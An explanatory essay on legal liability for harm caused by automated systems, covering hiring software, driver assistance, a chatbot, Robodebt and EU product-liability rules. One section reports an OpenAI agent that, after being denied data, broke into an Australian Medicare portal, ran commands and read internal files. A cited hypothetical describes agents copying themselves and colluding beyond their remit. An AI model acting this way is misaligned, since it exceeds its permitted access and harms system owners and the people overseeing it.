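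Workday disputes, among other things, whether its software was involved at all. It says that most of its customers have never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday also says that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

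The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't include rejection rates, so it can't distinguish an employer that rejected 90% of older applicants from one that rejected 99%. A useful comparison would need the ages of all applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs' expert received does not include age.

How recruiters used the software may also matter a great deal. Workday's account is largely right if they read every application and treated the score as one piece of advice. But if they looked only at the applicants the software ranked highest, it effectively rejected the rest, much as SCHUFA's credit scores could in effect decide loan applications.

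### The agent on the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It ran commands on the portal's server without a password, read internal files and created a small test file.

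An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare web portal without being told to, and nobody stopped it. The portal had denied it some information, and the agent found a way around the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and the government described the effect as relatively minor.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff did not notice it until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident about nine days after the email arrived.

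Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The case comes close to a responsibility gap, but people at OpenAI had chosen to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet, and they could have restricted it or watched it more closely.

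Neither side has reported any payment. The government announced a forensic investigation, which will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach. It plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### Who took the blame and who paid

| Case | What made the decision | What a person could have done | Who took the blame | Who paid | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Driving software with a test driver | Watched the road and braked | The driver, who has a conviction | Uber, in a private settlement | Nothing |
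| Benavides v. Tesla | A driver using Autopilot | Watched the road and braked | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%) | The driver settled; Tesla owes about $243 million | Tesla's appeal |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A chatbot | Tested its answers against the fare policy | The airline | The airline, about C$812 | Nothing |
| Robodebt | A fixed formula | Asked for payslips before claiming a debt | The government, including ministers and officials | The state | No appeal; the parties settled |
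| Mobley v. Workday | Disputed: software or recruiters | Read the applications that scored badly | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Hearing in March 2027 |
| Medicare portal | An AI agent | Restricted the agent or watched it | OpenAI | Nobody so far | Investigation and planned law |

In the two cases where an individual took much of the blame, that individual was at the wheel when someone died, and investigators could establish what the driver was doing in the last few seconds. The chatbot, Robodebt and Medicare agent cases involved no such person, so the organisation had to answer for what happened. The individuals criticised over Robodebt were those who had approved or defended the scheme.

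Putting a person at the controls seems to have had less effect on who paid than on who was prosecuted. Uber paid Herzberg's family even though the criminal case was against Vasquez, and Tesla owes far more than its share of the blame would suggest. Victims have good reason to sue an organisation, which usually has more money than its employee or customer. Prosecutors often need to show that a particular person was careless, which is easier with a video of a driver than with a company's decisions over several years.

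Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions choose whichever explanation attributes the decision to someone or something else. Air Canada said in effect that the software had acted alone, while Workday says that people decided, and Tesla's defence was similar to Workday's. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's explanation, and the Florida jury accepted Tesla's only in part.

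These six selected cases cannot show how often such outcomes occur. They are well known because somebody died, sued or held a press conference. Private settlements rarely become public, and people who never learn that software rejected them do not sue. The selection also matters within a single type of case, since someone who knew only about the earlier Autopilot trial would think that juries hold the driver responsible and not Tesla.

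To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of incidents and the outcome of each. This may be possible for cars, because American regulators have required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation since 2021. A similar list for benefits would have to include people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

### The European Union's new liability rules

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

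Proving a defect in complex software can be very hard, so the directive makes it easier for the injured person. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the person may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The directive also addresses part of the problem Matthias raised with his self-adjusting lift. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective, and manufacturers stay responsible for software updates under their control. A manufacturer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

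Under these rules, if a defect and a careless driver both contribute to a crash, the manufacturer is still fully liable to an injured bystander. In a case like Benavides, Tesla would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover some of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, however, so the total would be lower than the American one.

The directive would help much less in the other five cases, because it compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data.

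- Moffatt lost only money, as did most victims of Robodebt.
- Mobley complains of discrimination, which the directive does not cover.
- The Medicare portal belongs to a government agency, and only individuals can claim.
- Uber's car was a prototype, so the company could argue that it had never put the car on the market.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with some of these situations. It would have applied to claims that a company or person had been careless. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the harm, the court would have presumed that the breach had led to the output, though the company could have tried to disprove this.

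An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program could have used this presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Such an applicant now has to rely on national liability law and existing discrimination law. Discrimination law can require an employer to prove that it did not discriminate, but its requirements for software suppliers are less clear.

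### Making AI agents identifiable

The Medicare case raises the problem of tracing an agent to a company, which product liability was not designed to handle. OpenAI could identify the agent in that case as its own, but an agent that hires other agents from several companies may be much harder to trace.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI system speed up his home internet. The system makes 17 copies of itself and works with other companies' agents to route his traffic through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that its agent authorised the connection.

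Many legal scholars think the law only has to decide which people should answer for what an AI system does. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among *human beings*". Legislators have largely taken the same approach. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU never created one. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

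Arbel and colleagues agree that each action by an agent should be traceable to a person, which they call thin identity. But they think this will not be enough when agents work for long periods with little supervision, because an owner may be unable to prevent a harmful act that the agent neither mentioned nor asked about. They therefore want the law to penalise agents directly. This requires thick identity, which means sorting agents into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm.

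One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Every legally valid action would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and an agent in charge could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate. The owners would be on record and could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

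Paying damages would leave an A-corp with less money for computing power, which its agents need whatever their goals are. The agents in charge would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The argument requires only that agents respond to incentives, not that they be conscious.

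But a certificate can identify an agent only when the agent uses it. An agent needs one to sign a contract that a court will enforce, but not to break into a badly protected server. In a case like the Medicare breach, investigators would still have to trace the computers involved, and a company could still wait 83 days before telling anyone.

What the A-corp owns also limits the penalty. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of causing $1 million in damage, and avoiding it would cost $20,000. The expected damage is $100,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But an A-corp with only $50,000 can lose at most that amount, so it would value the risk at $5,000 and take the shortcut. A legislature could require A-corps to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask how the agents behave.

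Penalties also deter an agent only if it has future plans to protect. An agent that exists for a single research task, as the one on the Medicare portal may have, loses nothing if its A-corp later runs out of money. With such agents, the threat of a penalty would have to influence the people who decide what the agent can access and who monitors it.
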